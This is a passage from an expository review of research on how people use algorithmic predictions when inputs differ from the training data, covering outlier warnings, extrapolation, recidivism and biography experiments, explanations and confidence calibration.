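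Anchoring is hard to demonstrate. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins criticises an experiment in which adjustment was visible only when participants disagreed with the AI. Participants who agreed might have adjusted too little from an anchor, or might simply have deferred to the AI. A numerical task shows how far and in which direction people adjusted, but a small adjustment can still have either cause.

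People might also anchor on their own previous correction, which would be one way naïve adjusting comes about. An agent who has just added 2 to the predictions for three flats in a row may start from +2 when a large house appears. This would do a lot of harm when people see both kinds of home, as in the experiment, but none when they see only one.

Alternatively, people may form a single opinion of the algorithm and apply it to all its predictions. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) considers the hypothesis that people judge an AI by one overall ability across tasks. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju let 611 online participants delegate two unrelated prediction tasks to an AI. The AI's errors in one task affected how much participants used it in the other. In the housing example, bad predictions for large houses would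 lower an agent's opinion of the model and lead the agent to overcorrect its predictions for flats. Good predictions for flats would raise that opinion and lead the agent to correct the predictions for large houses too little.

Inattention would produce the same pattern. An agent who never looks at the floor area loses little when all the homes are alike, because the same correction works for all of them, but loses a lot when the homes are mixed. So the first experiment can't show whether people overlook the unusual feature or see it but don't act on it.

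Adjusting predictions for flats and large houses by similar amounts can also be sensible when an agent is unsure which kind of home is on the screen. To minimise expected squared error, an agent who is 80% sure should add 5.6 to the prediction for a home that is probably a flat (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20) and 16.4 for one that is probably a large house. An agent with no idea should add 11 to both. *Warnings and Endorsements* describes naïve adjusting as a behavioural bias, which is fair if participants could tell which cases were outliers. If they were unsure, some of the similarity in their adjustments was sensible.

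### Labelling the cases

In the second experiment, the researchers showed participants a warning when a case's feature values were outliers and an endorsement when they were inliers. Warnings alone reduced the average deviation from the optimal prediction by 35%, endorsements alone by 28%, and both together by 49%.

Participants did better with both warnings and endorsements than with warnings alone, even though an endorsement adds no information if every outlier carries a warning, because any case without one must then be an inlier. Perhaps they didn't draw that conclusion, or didn't assume that the system would flag every outlier. Or perhaps the endorsement reminded them to leave the prediction alone. If either of the first two explanations is right, a system that shows no message for familiar inputs loses some of the benefit.

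Even with both messages, people probably deviated more than they would have if they had faced only one kind of case. If participants without messages in the second experiment were as far off as the mixed group in the first, their deviation would have had to fall by 59% to 64% to match the groups that saw a single kind. A reduction of 49% leaves it 24% to 41% higher than in those groups. This comparison is rough because it combines two experiments, but it suggests that knowing which cases are unfamiliar solves most, though not all, of the problem.

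Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, found a similar double benefit from a different kind of message, which told people how accurate an AI was on particular groups of cases. In their studies, 225 participants judged whether reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy both by helping people notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was accurate, which are roughly the aims of a warning and an endorsement. But writing such a description requires first measuring the AI's accuracy on that group, and a truly new kind of input has no results to measure.

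Endorsements may also lead people to put in less effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. An endorsement could have the same effect, though the experiment did not test this. The reduced effort would do little harm if the model's predictions for familiar inputs needed no correction, but an agent who only glances at an endorsed flat may forget to add 2 for the new heating.

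Agarwal and colleagues also found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, partly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. An agent who thinks they know the town well may therefore keep adjusting an endorsed price that they should leave alone.

### Just beyond the range

A warning that is either on or off is the same for a home of 121 square metres as for one of 200. This could cause errors on fringeliers, the cases just outside the training range. Leaving heating aside, the straight-line model is 18 too low for a house of 160 square metres but only 2.25 too low for one of 125. An agent who has learned to add 18 whenever a warning appears would overshoot the price of the smaller house by almost 16, whereas ignoring the warning would leave the estimate only 2.25 too low.

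Warnings and endorsements remained useful in the third experiment, which included fringeliers. This is reassuring, because any real system has to draw a line somewhere and some cases will fall just past it. How much harm fringeliers do depends on how common they are and how quickly the model's error grows. If a model's predictions go badly wrong immediately outside its range, the agent should get a full warning at 121 square metres. If the error grows slowly, a message such as "this home is 5 square metres larger than any in the training data" would be more useful to the agent than a plain warning.

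### What a warning system needs

At a minimum, a warning system needs the range of every feature in the training data. A company that buys a model from a supplier may not have these ranges. A system that checks only ranges would also miss unusual combinations of features, such as the patient's age and ethnicity in the medical example.

Among the works that *Warnings and Endorsements* cites is an article by Ghorbani on the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure for finding such combinations. It expresses how far a case lies from the average of the training data, taking into account how the features vary together. For two features it is

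distance² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

where a and b are the numbers of standard deviations by which the features differ from their averages, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose that floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.9. A home that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 1.5. A home that is 1.5 above average in floor area but 1.5 below average in rooms has a distance of about 6.7. Neither figure is remarkable on its own, but large homes with very few rooms hardly ever occur in the data.

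This measure can also miss unfamiliar inputs. If a model was trained only on studio flats and homes of 120 square metres, a mid-sized home can be unlike any training example yet lie exactly at the average, giving it a distance of zero. A system that looks for the nearest training examples would catch this case.

Predictions for unfamiliar inputs can also be accurate. A straight line would correctly predict the price of a house of 160 square metres if the price curve had no bend. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, presents a method meant to detect the shifts that make predictions worse, using only a small set of new cases whose true answers are unknown. The method trains further models to agree with the original one on the training data and disagree with it on the new cases. If this is unusually easy, the training data do not determine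 the answers for the new cases, just as sales of small homes do not determine the price of a house of 160 square metres. However, the method tests a whole set of cases, so an agent with one house to price would need a different one.

If a model's past mistakes are on record, a system can learn from them. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to recognise where an AI was likely to err, and used it to tell people about the AI's strengths and limitations. This method can reveal weaknesses on ordinary inputs, which a range check would never flag. But it requires cases where the model is already known to be wrong, and there are none yet for houses of 160 square metres.

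None of these checks can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. After the new railway station opens, the system would still endorse predictions for ordinary flats, even though those predictions are now too low. Balakrishnan mentions a fraud detector that performs poorly on new kinds of scam. If the scammers make their transactions look ordinary, the system will endorse the detector's mistakes. An endorsement only means that the input is familiar, but people could easily take it to mean that the prediction is right.

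False alarms are a further problem when outliers are rare. Suppose 10 homes in 100 are large, and the system flags nine of them but also flags nine of the 90 flats by mistake. Half of its warnings are then false, even though it classifies nine homes in ten correctly. An agent who knows this should make a smaller correction after a warning. In a laboratory experiment, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*) found that people take the quality of a warning into account, but less than they should. When the event was unlikely, what people would pay for a warning did not fully reflect the cost of additional false alarms.

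Finally, the warnings in these experiments did not include a correction, so the agent who sees one still has to work out that the house is worth more than the model predicts, and by how much.

### Whether people extrapolate better than the model

Psychologists have used function-learning experiments to study how people extrapolate. A participant sees the value of one quantity, predicts the value of another and then learns the correct answer. After many trials, the participant makes predictions for inputs outside the practised range, without feedback. The experiments involve no algorithm, so they show how people extrapolate on their own.

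*Extrapolation* (DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel, 1997) is the best-known of these studies. Participants practised with inputs from the middle of a scale and then predicted outputs for inputs nearer its ends. Some learned a straight-line relation and others learned one of two curves. Participants continued the trend outside the practised range, though their predictions were straighter than the curves. If they had merely remembered examples, they would have repeated the answer for the nearest one, and their predictions would have gone flat.

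DeLosh and colleagues proposed a model of this behaviour that combines memory with a simple rule. A person recalls the nearest practised example and continues from there along the slope suggested by neighbouring examples:

prediction = answer for nearest example + local slope × distance from that example

An agent who has seen only small homes would price the 160-square-metre house by starting from a 120-square-metre home worth 410 and adding 3 for each of the 40 extra square metres. The result is 530, the same as the straight-line model's prediction. The agent and the model have learned the same trend from the same sales, so neither accounts for the bend in prices.

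The comparison gives a different result with other algorithms. A decision tree predicts the average price of the training homes in the same group, so its predictions stay constant for homes larger than the largest training home. Suppose prices follow a smooth curve, 50 + 0.02 × area², instead of a line with a bend. The table compares several algorithms with a person who follows the local trend at 120 square metres.

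| True relation | Algorithm | Algorithm's prediction for 160 m² | Trend-following person | Expected price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line that bends at 120 | Straight line | 530 | 530 | 548 |
| Line that bends at 120 | Decision tree (average of homes from 110 to 120) | 395 | 530 | 548 |
| Smooth curve | Straight line fitted to homes from 40 to 120 | 445 | 530 | 562 |
| Smooth curve | Curve of the correct form | 562 | 530 | 562 |

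The person is much more accurate than the decision tree. The person is also more accurate than a straight line fitted to curved data, because the slope near the edge of the range is a better guide than the average slope. But an algorithm that has found the right curve is more accurate than the person. Unaided extrapolation therefore improves most on algorithms whose predictions level off outside the training range, such as decision trees and some neural networks.

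Later research found that people favour rising straight lines in particular. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, arranged participants in chains and trained each one on the previous participant's answers. Whatever relation a chain started with, the answers usually ended up close to a rising straight line. People who expect such a line will extrapolate well when the true relation is one, but badly when it levels off or turns downward.

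People make systematic errors even when extrapolating straight lines. DeLosh and colleagues found that people's answers were too low when they extrapolated a rising line. In *Why People Underestimate y When Extrapolating in Linear Functions*, Kwantes and Neal (2006) found that this happened reliably only for inputs below the practised range. One explanation is that people expect an input of zero to go with an outcome of zero. In the housing example, a flat of 20 square metres should sell for 110, because the price line starts at 50. Someone who expects the line to start at zero would guess too low.

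Bott and Heit (2004), in *Nonmonotonic Extrapolation in Function Learning*, found that participants could sometimes continue a pattern that rises and falls, not just a straight line. Individuals also differ widely in how they extrapolate. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Differences in Learning and Transfer*, taught people a V-shaped relation. Some grasped the pattern and extended it beyond the practised range, while others had apparently memorised examples and gave nearly flat answers. The second group would be of little help in correcting a decision tree, because its predictions are also flat outside the training range.

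These tasks involve abstract quantities, so participants have only the examples to go on. The agent, however, may know that larger houses in the town tend to come with land, and what land is worth. That knowledge, rather than greater skill at spotting trends, would let the agent improve on the straight line's 530.

An agent can also extrapolate the model's errors instead of the prices. If the agent has practised only on small homes, the errors have averaged zero at every size, so extending that trend gives a correction of zero for the house of 160 square metres. Sales of homes just outside the training range would be more informative. The model is 2.25 too low at 125 square metres and 4.5 too low at 130, and a straight line through those errors gives the correct error of 18 at 160. But individual sale prices can easily vary by more than 4.5, so the agent might need many such sales to notice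 the trend.

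## Classification decisions when the data have shifted

An estate agent who knows that a model undervalues large houses can raise its estimates for them. But a judge can only accept or reject a classification, such as a prediction that a defendant will miss a court date. A judge who knows that the algorithm does badly on young defendants still doesn't know which of its predictions about them are wrong. To improve on them, the judge has to recognise the individual mistakes or be able to predict better alone.

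Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, suspected that earlier experiments had favoured the algorithm. Researchers usually split a dataset at random, train the algorithm on one part and show participants cases from the other. The test cases then resemble the training data, so the algorithm makes few mistakes for people to catch. Liu and colleagues expected people to contribute more on cases unlike the training data, so they designed an experiment with both kinds.

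### Young defendants and short biographies

Two of Liu and colleagues' three tasks concerned recidivism. In the ICPSR task, which uses US Department of Justice records, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In the COMPAS task, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Participants saw seven facts about each defendant, including age, race, sex and criminal record. In the third task, BIOS, they read a short online biography and decided whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Liu and colleagues chose these five because an algorithm easily confuses them.

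For each task, the researchers trained a simple linear model on only part of the range of one attribute, and cases outside that part were out-of-distribution. They trained the ICPSR model on defendants aged 25 or over, the COMPAS model on defendants aged 26 or over, and the BIOS model on biographies of at least 281 characters.

Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online and divided equally among six groups. Everyone judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases. One group had no help. Two groups saw the model's predictions and explanations for five or six practice examples, then judged the 20 test cases alone. The other three groups saw a prediction and an explanation for every test case. Liu and colleagues report all six as human–AI teams or compare them with the model in the same way, but only the last three had advice to rely on while answering.

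### A smaller shortfall, but no clear win

The accuracy of the unaided group and of the model on the same cases was as follows.

| Task | Cases | Unaided people | Model | People minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Familiar (25 and over) | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 |
| ICPSR | Unfamiliar (under 25) | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 |
| COMPAS | Familiar (26 and over) | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 |
| COMPAS | Unfamiliar (under 26) | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 |
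| BIOS | Familiar (longer texts) | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 |
| BIOS | Unfamiliar (shorter texts) | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 |

Liu and colleagues balanced the recidivism cases so that guessing would be right half the time, which means the model was only five percentage points more accurate than guessing on young ICPSR defendants.

On familiar cases, all six groups in all three tasks were significantly less accurate than the model. On unfamiliar cases, the gap was smaller for nearly every group. Four of the six ICPSR groups and one of the six COMPAS groups were slightly more accurate than the model on unfamiliar defendants, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On short biographies, all six groups were still significantly less accurate than the model.

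The group that came out furthest ahead in ICPSR and the only group that came out ahead in COMPAS had both explored the model during practice and then answered without seeing its predictions. Their results are therefore little evidence of whether people catch mistakes in advice they can see. In both recidivism tasks, accuracy did not differ detectably between the six groups on either kind of case. Even on familiar defendants, where the model was clearly better than the participants, seeing its predictions did not measurably improve their answers.

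### How a gap can shrink by itself

A participant who tossed a coin for every ICPSR defendant would be 18.4 points behind the model on familiar cases and 5 points behind on unfamiliar ones. The gap would shrink by 13.4 points even though coin tosses are no more accurate for young defendants than for older ones.

The same thing happens when people follow a fixed share of the advice without regard to whether it is right. With two options, they fall behind the model by

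shortfall = (1 − a) × (2p − 1)

where p is the model's accuracy and a is the share of its predictions that they follow. Someone who follows 70% of the predictions falls 11 points behind a model that is right 68.4% of the time, but only 3 points behind one that is right 55% of the time.

The accuracy gap between the model and unaided participants, who never saw a prediction, shrank by 8.4 points in ICPSR, 3.9 in COMPAS and 12.4 in BIOS when the data shifted. In the recidivism tasks, these participants were also less accurate on the young defendants than on the older ones, so the gap shrank only because the model's accuracy fell further.

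The choice of test cases probably exaggerated the change. Liu and colleagues compared several age ranges and picked the one that gave the largest drop in the model's accuracy, which is a reasonable way to find a severe shift. But they also drew five random samples of test cases and kept the one with the largest drop. This favours a sample whose familiar cases happen to be easy for the model and whose unfamiliar cases happen to be hard. With 180 cases of each kind, picking the largest of five independent drops would overstate the drop by about five or six points on average. These chance differences in difficulty affect people less than the model, so part of the overstatement carries over into the narrowing of the gap between them. Liu and colleagues note that the familiar ICPSR cases in their sample were easier for the model than those in the full test set.

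### Agreement with right and wrong predictions

To see whether people themselves behaved differently, Liu and colleagues measured how often participants agreed with the model when it was right and, separately, when it was wrong. Neither rate changes merely because the model makes more mistakes.

Participants given the ICPSR data agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often on young defendants than on older ones. When the defendant was young, all six groups agreed significantly less often with the model's wrong predictions, and five also agreed less often with its right ones. The pattern was similar but weaker with the COMPAS data. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seemed to recognise that the model was more likely to be wrong about young defendants.

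Agreement also fell in the unaided group, which casts doubt on this reading because these participants had no predictions to distrust. They judged young defendants differently from a model that had not been trained on any. In COMPAS, overall agreement was significantly lower for young defendants in all three groups that answered alone, but in only one of the three groups that saw predictions. This suggests that seeing predictions led people to agree with the model in cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, but the evidence is weak because a significant result and a non-significant one may differ only slightly.

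The accuracies in the table give a rough estimate of how often the unaided ICPSR participants agreed with right and wrong predictions. If they agreed equally often with both on familiar defendants, which is about what Liu and colleagues found, an accuracy of 60.9% means that they agreed with about 80% of each. If their overall agreement fell to 70% on young defendants, an accuracy of 55.9% means that they agreed with about 74% of the right predictions and 66% of the wrong ones. So their answers contained some information that the model's predictions lacked, which is what Alur and colleagues' test of expertise is meant to detect.

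It was not much information, however. Under the same assumptions, when a participant and the model disagreed about a young defendant, the participant was right about 51% of the time. An ideal decision-maker who saw only their two answers could be right on only about 56% of these defendants. Liu and colleagues had hoped that a weaker model would make it easier for a person and a model together to beat either one alone, but here both were so close to guessing that combining them could gain almost nothing.

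Liu and colleagues assigned participants to groups at random, so they could also measure the effect of the advice itself. On unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, people who saw the model's predictions generally gave the same wrong answers as the model more often than people who answered alone. This is direct evidence that people over-rely on the model for unfamiliar inputs, which a comparison of familiar and unfamiliar cases cannot provide.

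People who saw the model's predictions also did not distinguish well between right and wrong ones. For young defendants, only one of the three groups with advice in each recidivism task agreed significantly more often with right predictions than with wrong ones. Among the groups that answered alone, answers matched right predictions significantly more often in two of three groups in ICPSR and all three in COMPAS, although the paper's text and a chart caption are inconsistent about the unaided COMPAS results. For familiar defendants, no group in either task agreed significantly more often with right predictions, and ICPSR participants who had interactive explanations throughout agreed significantly more often with wrong ones. Perhaps the model's mistakes on familiar defendants involve people who look like typical reoffenders but aren't, or who don't look like them but are, and these cases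 mislead people too.

### Why the biographies gave a different result

In the profession task, participants agreed with the model about as often on short biographies as on long ones. The difference was below four points, and agreement was, if anything, higher on the short texts. Participants agreed with wrong predictions at similar rates for both lengths in every group that saw predictions, but they agreed with correct predictions more often on the short texts.

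Liu and colleagues offer confidence as an explanation. Readers of a long biography form a strong opinion of their own and overrule the model even when it is right, while a short biography may not tell them enough to decide, so they rely on the model. This is plausible, because a shift in the data can take information away from the person as well as the algorithm. If a biography says only that someone has practised in Boston for ten years, the reader has little basis for overruling even a poor prediction.

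But unaided participants were more accurate on the short biographies (68.4%) than on the long ones (63.5%), so they generally did not lack information. Short biographies may simply state the profession more directly. A reader needs only one decisive phrase, while the model adds up weights for all the words and has fewer of them in a short text. Participants may still have felt less sure of their answers on short texts. The pilot interviews can't show whether they did, because the 15 participants compared their confidence between tasks, not between long and short texts.

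Greater accuracy is a simpler explanation for at least some of the pattern. People who get more answers right will automatically match more of the model's right predictions. The unaided group also matched more of the model's right answers on short biographies. Those participants never saw the model, so they could hardly have been relying on it.

A task with five options also makes agreement rates harder to interpret. Suppose someone ignores the model, is right 68% of the time regardless of whether the model is right, and spreads the remaining answers evenly over the four wrong professions. This person will match 68% of the model's right predictions and only 8% of its wrong ones, a 60-point gap that looks like excellent discrimination even though the person never used the advice. In the experiment, the gap was often about 20 points and sometimes reached 30 to 40 on short biographies. It was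 below 60 presumably because people and the model tend to confuse the same professions, such as surgeon and physician.

The model's advice was also more useful in this task. Even on short biographies, the model was 8.2 points more accurate than unaided participants, and seeing its predictions generally made people more accurate on both kinds of text. Participants copied more of its mistakes, but they gained more from its correct answers. On young defendants, the model was no more accurate than the participants, and they had no such gain to offset the mistakes they copied.

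### Letting people question the model

Liu and colleagues hoped that people would judge the model better if they could experiment with it. Their ordinary explanations used colour to mark the facts or words that counted for and against a prediction. The interactive versions let participants edit details of a defendant's profile, such as age or type of offence, and see whether the prediction changed. In the profession task, participants could delete words from the biography.

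The interactive explanations did not improve accuracy over the ordinary ones or reduce agreement with wrong predictions. In ICPSR, the group that had them throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often. But participants in both recidivism tasks were more likely to call the model's help useful when they had interactive explanations while answering. Participants who used them took about 12 minutes to complete the session, compared with 7 for the others.

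The interactive tools may have drawn attention to the wrong facts. At the end, participants named the three facts that had influenced them most. In ICPSR, the best predictors were earlier failures to appear, arrests and convictions, but people who had used the tools were less likely to name these and more likely to name age and type of offence. In COMPAS, they were more likely to name race and sex. Liu and colleagues warn that interactive explanations might reinforce existing biases, though they call this part of the study exploratory and note that race helped predict the outcome in the COMPAS data.

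A more basic limitation of the age slider is that a participant who moves it from 30 to 22 sees what the model would predict for a 22-year-old defendant, but not that the training data included no defendants of that age. Task difficulty may also matter. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when decisions were easy but not when they were hard.

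### Telling people about the shift

The interface gave participants no sign that the ICPSR model was trained only on defendants aged 25 and over. The experiment therefore tested whether participants would notice the problem or compensate for it unprompted, and a low score could reflect missing information as much as poor judgement.

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how people rely on machine learning models under covariate shift. Liu and colleagues say it examined people who knew that the distribution had shifted. Participants in the two studies were therefore in different positions, so a difference in reliance would not necessarily be a contradiction. People who don't know about a shift must infer it from strange predictions before they can decide to trust the model less because of it.

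In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants in an online study saw health predictions with a score based on dataset shift. They found predictions with a low score less trustworthy and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. These measures don't show whether participants went on to reject the wrong predictions and keep the right ones.

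Warnings helped people adjust numerical predictions for outliers, but they may not help as much with classifications. Suppose a perfect warning system led people to follow the model on familiar cases and answer alone on unfamiliar ones. For young ICPSR defendants, this would raise accuracy from the model's 55.0% to the participants' 55.9%. For short biographies, it would lower accuracy from 76.6% to 68.4%, because the model is still better than the participants outside its training range. A warning helps people choose between two answers only if the model's accuracy drops below their own, and they can't tell whether it has just from being warned that an input is unfamiliar.

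### When one answer was too common in the training data

Training data can differ from later cases in how common each answer is, even when the inputs are familiar. This is known as class imbalance when some answers are rare in the training data. For example, during an outbreak of dengue fever, a hospital may collect thousands of dengue cases and relatively few colds. A model trained on them will overdiagnose dengue once the outbreak is over, even in patients with ordinary symptoms. This resembles the example of the new railway station more than that of the large house, because the same symptoms now point to a different disease and nothing in the patient's file looks unusual.

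*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested how people respond to such a model. The researchers generated artificial patients with a cold, influenza or dengue and trained two models. One learned from equal numbers of each disease, and the other from cases that were about 90% dengue. When the symptoms are uninformative, the second model's best estimate is therefore a 90% chance of dengue. On the same test set, which included all three diseases, the balanced model was right 81.9% of the time and the unbalanced one 73.2%.

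Forty-six people diagnosed 60 patients with each model's help, answering both before and after seeing its advice. For each model, the researchers selected 30 cases in which the advice was right and 30 in which it was wrong, so differences in behaviour would not be due to one model being right more often in the experiment.

With the balanced model, participants switched from a wrong first answer to right advice 55% of the time on average, and from a right first answer to wrong advice 42% of the time. With the unbalanced model, these figures were 12% and 25%. Participants became much less willing to change their answers, and the changes they did make were more often for the worse.

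The researchers suggest that people noticed the model kept diagnosing dengue and stopped relying on it, even where it was right. That would be an overreaction, like that of an agent who stops using the house-price model for flats because it failed on a large house. But the experiment's cover story could also explain the behavior. It described dengue as very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases, whereas the patients in the experiment had dengue at least as often as either of the other diseases. Participants who believed the story had good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, but the study counted this as a failure to rely on correct advice.

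The model's preference also influenced participants' own first diagnoses. Over the session with the unbalanced model, they became more likely to diagnose dengue before seeing the advice for a patient, and with the balanced model they became less likely to. The researchers regard this as the model's bias reinforcing base-rate neglect, the human habit of giving too little weight to how common something is. They added the analysis of change over time after registering their plan, and 46 people is a small sample for such a subtle effect. If it holds up, an algorithm can influence people a good deal even when they rarely switch to its advice, because their first answers no longer show what they would have thought without it.

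### The average across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the analysis of 106 experiments that Mishra and colleagues mention, is the most cited summary of how people and algorithms perform together. It combines 370 results published between January 2020 and June 2023, expressing each as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.2 is a difference of 2 points.

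On average, people with an algorithm's help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the algorithm (g = −0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). Liu and colleagues' recidivism and profession tasks were both of this kind, but people with help did better than people alone only in the profession groups.

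The result depended strongly on whether the person or the algorithm was better alone. When the algorithm was better, the combination did worse than the algorithm alone (g = −0.54), and when the person was better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment in which an algorithm was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the algorithm, still below the algorithm alone. In classifying photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the algorithm. The researchers tentatively suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice.

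A shift in the data could turn the first situation into the second by making the algorithm worse than the person, which is essentially what Liu and colleagues had hoped for. In their experiment it produced at best a tie, with people 0.9 points ahead of the model on young ICPSR defendants. The reason for people's relative performance also differed, which may matter more than whether they outperformed the algorithm. People did better in the bird task because they were good at recognising birds, but they caught up with the ICPSR model because it had become bad at judging defendants. Only the people in the bird task had much knowledge with which to correct the algorithm's advice.

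In *AutoAnalysis*, a later analysis of newer systems, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies and extract their results, and did small checks themselves. The October 2026 version includes 420 papers on generative AI. People using generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people using AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). This time, results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that such comparisons between experiments don't establish the cause.

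Neither analysis separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and the newer one excludes simple classifiers such as those of Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues argue that most experiments draw their test cases at random from the same data as the training cases. If so, the averages mainly describe how people use algorithms in the conditions that suit the algorithms best.

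## Explanations and confidence scores on unfamiliar inputs

A system can show people how the model reached a prediction, or how likely the prediction is to be right, without checking whether the input is familiar. Either could help people catch mistakes on unfamiliar inputs if those inputs produced odd-looking explanations or low confidence scores.

### A small apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments on the first kind of clue, with 1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model that used either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Some participants saw the model's formula, which lists how much each feature adds to the price, and others saw only which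 features it used. The researchers made the two models give the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more, of which the last two were unusual. The strangest had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet (67 square metres). The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the bathrooms accounted for $1.05 million of its $1.5 million prediction, which was far too high. This apartment was unusual because of its combination of features, as a large home with very few rooms would be.

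The researchers had expected the formula to help people spot the mistake, but participants who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's price than those who didn't. Participants shown the two-feature formula gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. The second experiment, which used prices divided by ten in case New York prices had confused people, gave the same result.

The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no sale price to compare with the estimates. The other unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real. Participants who had a model priced it more accurately than the model did, but less accurately than a group without one. Seeing the model's formula made their estimates worse. On the ten ordinary apartments, however, having a model made people more accurate.

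### Was there too much to look at?

In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and showing them its formula no longer did any detectable harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest information overload as one possible reason for the difference. People looking at a screen full of numbers may not notice an odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, but participants in the third experiment had already looked at each apartment without that distraction.

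The second is anchoring. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it, and their guess stayed on the screen. Those who knew the two-feature formula guessed accurately, which gave them a second high number to anchor on. Those who didn't know the formula apparently assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, and guessed lower.

The fourth experiment did not ask participants to guess and used only the two-feature model. Some participants also saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, participants who saw the formula again corrected the model less, so the harm did not depend on the guessing. Participants who saw the message made larger corrections, and among them, seeing the formula made no detectable difference.

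These results suggest that attention matters, but the amount of information may not be the main problem. In both of the first two experiments, the group with the two-feature formula gave the average price closest to the model's for the three-bathroom apartment. If people were mainly overloaded, the eight-feature formula should have done more harm. A short, visible sum may make a price look justified. The message also asked people to adjust, so it tested more than whether they had noticed the layout. Like the outlier warnings for numerical predictions, it requires a way to detect unusual cases.

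Written explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants answered 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw its explanation, they felt more confident but answered 48.8% correctly. Liu and colleagues' interactive explanations did not help people reject wrong predictions.

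### When two assessments agree

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, an AI assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone and from both together. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and fuller displays added the two separate assessments, written explanations or both. The fullest display raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9% because people followed the advice more often, with no detectable gain in catching errors.

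Showing the separate verdicts changed participants' behaviour only when the verdicts agreed. Participants then followed right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). They treated agreement as evidence that the combined advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference, and participants overrode wrong advice about 46% of the time either way.

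Mishra and colleagues note that the verdicts could share the same assumptions and errors because they all came from one model, GPT-5.1. They did not choose cars unlike the AI's training data, but shared errors are a particular risk with unfamiliar inputs. Two house-price models trained on the same small homes could predict similar prices for a 160-square-metre house and both be 18,000 euros too low.

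### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is a model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is actually right, so that predictions with a score of 90% are right nine times in ten, those with a score of 70% are right seven times in ten, and so on. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers usually group its predictions by score and calculate

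expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in group × |accuracy − average score|)

A calibrated confidence score can be useless for deciding which predictions to trust. A model that is right in 75% of cases and always shows 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence scores match its accuracy, also depends on the cases it is given. Suppose a model trained only on small homes predicts whether a home will sell within a month. It gives a score of 90% to its predictions for 80 flats and 20 large houses. It is right for 90% of the flats, which matches its score, but for only 60% of the houses.

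| | Homes | Score | Right predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats | 80 | 90% | 72 | 90% |
| Large houses | 20 | 90% | 12 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 90% | 84 | 84% |

Anyone who checks only the total will see a gap of 6 points and miss the gap of 30 points for large houses. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get 84 or fewer right out of 100 about 4% of the time, so the total could be due to chance. But it would get 12 or fewer of the 20 large houses right less than 0.1% of the time. Keeping a separate record for large houses would therefore expose the problem much sooner.

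Now suppose that an estate agent working alone is right three times in four on both kinds of home, and that the agent's errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model's accuracy is p and the agent's is h, then when they disagree

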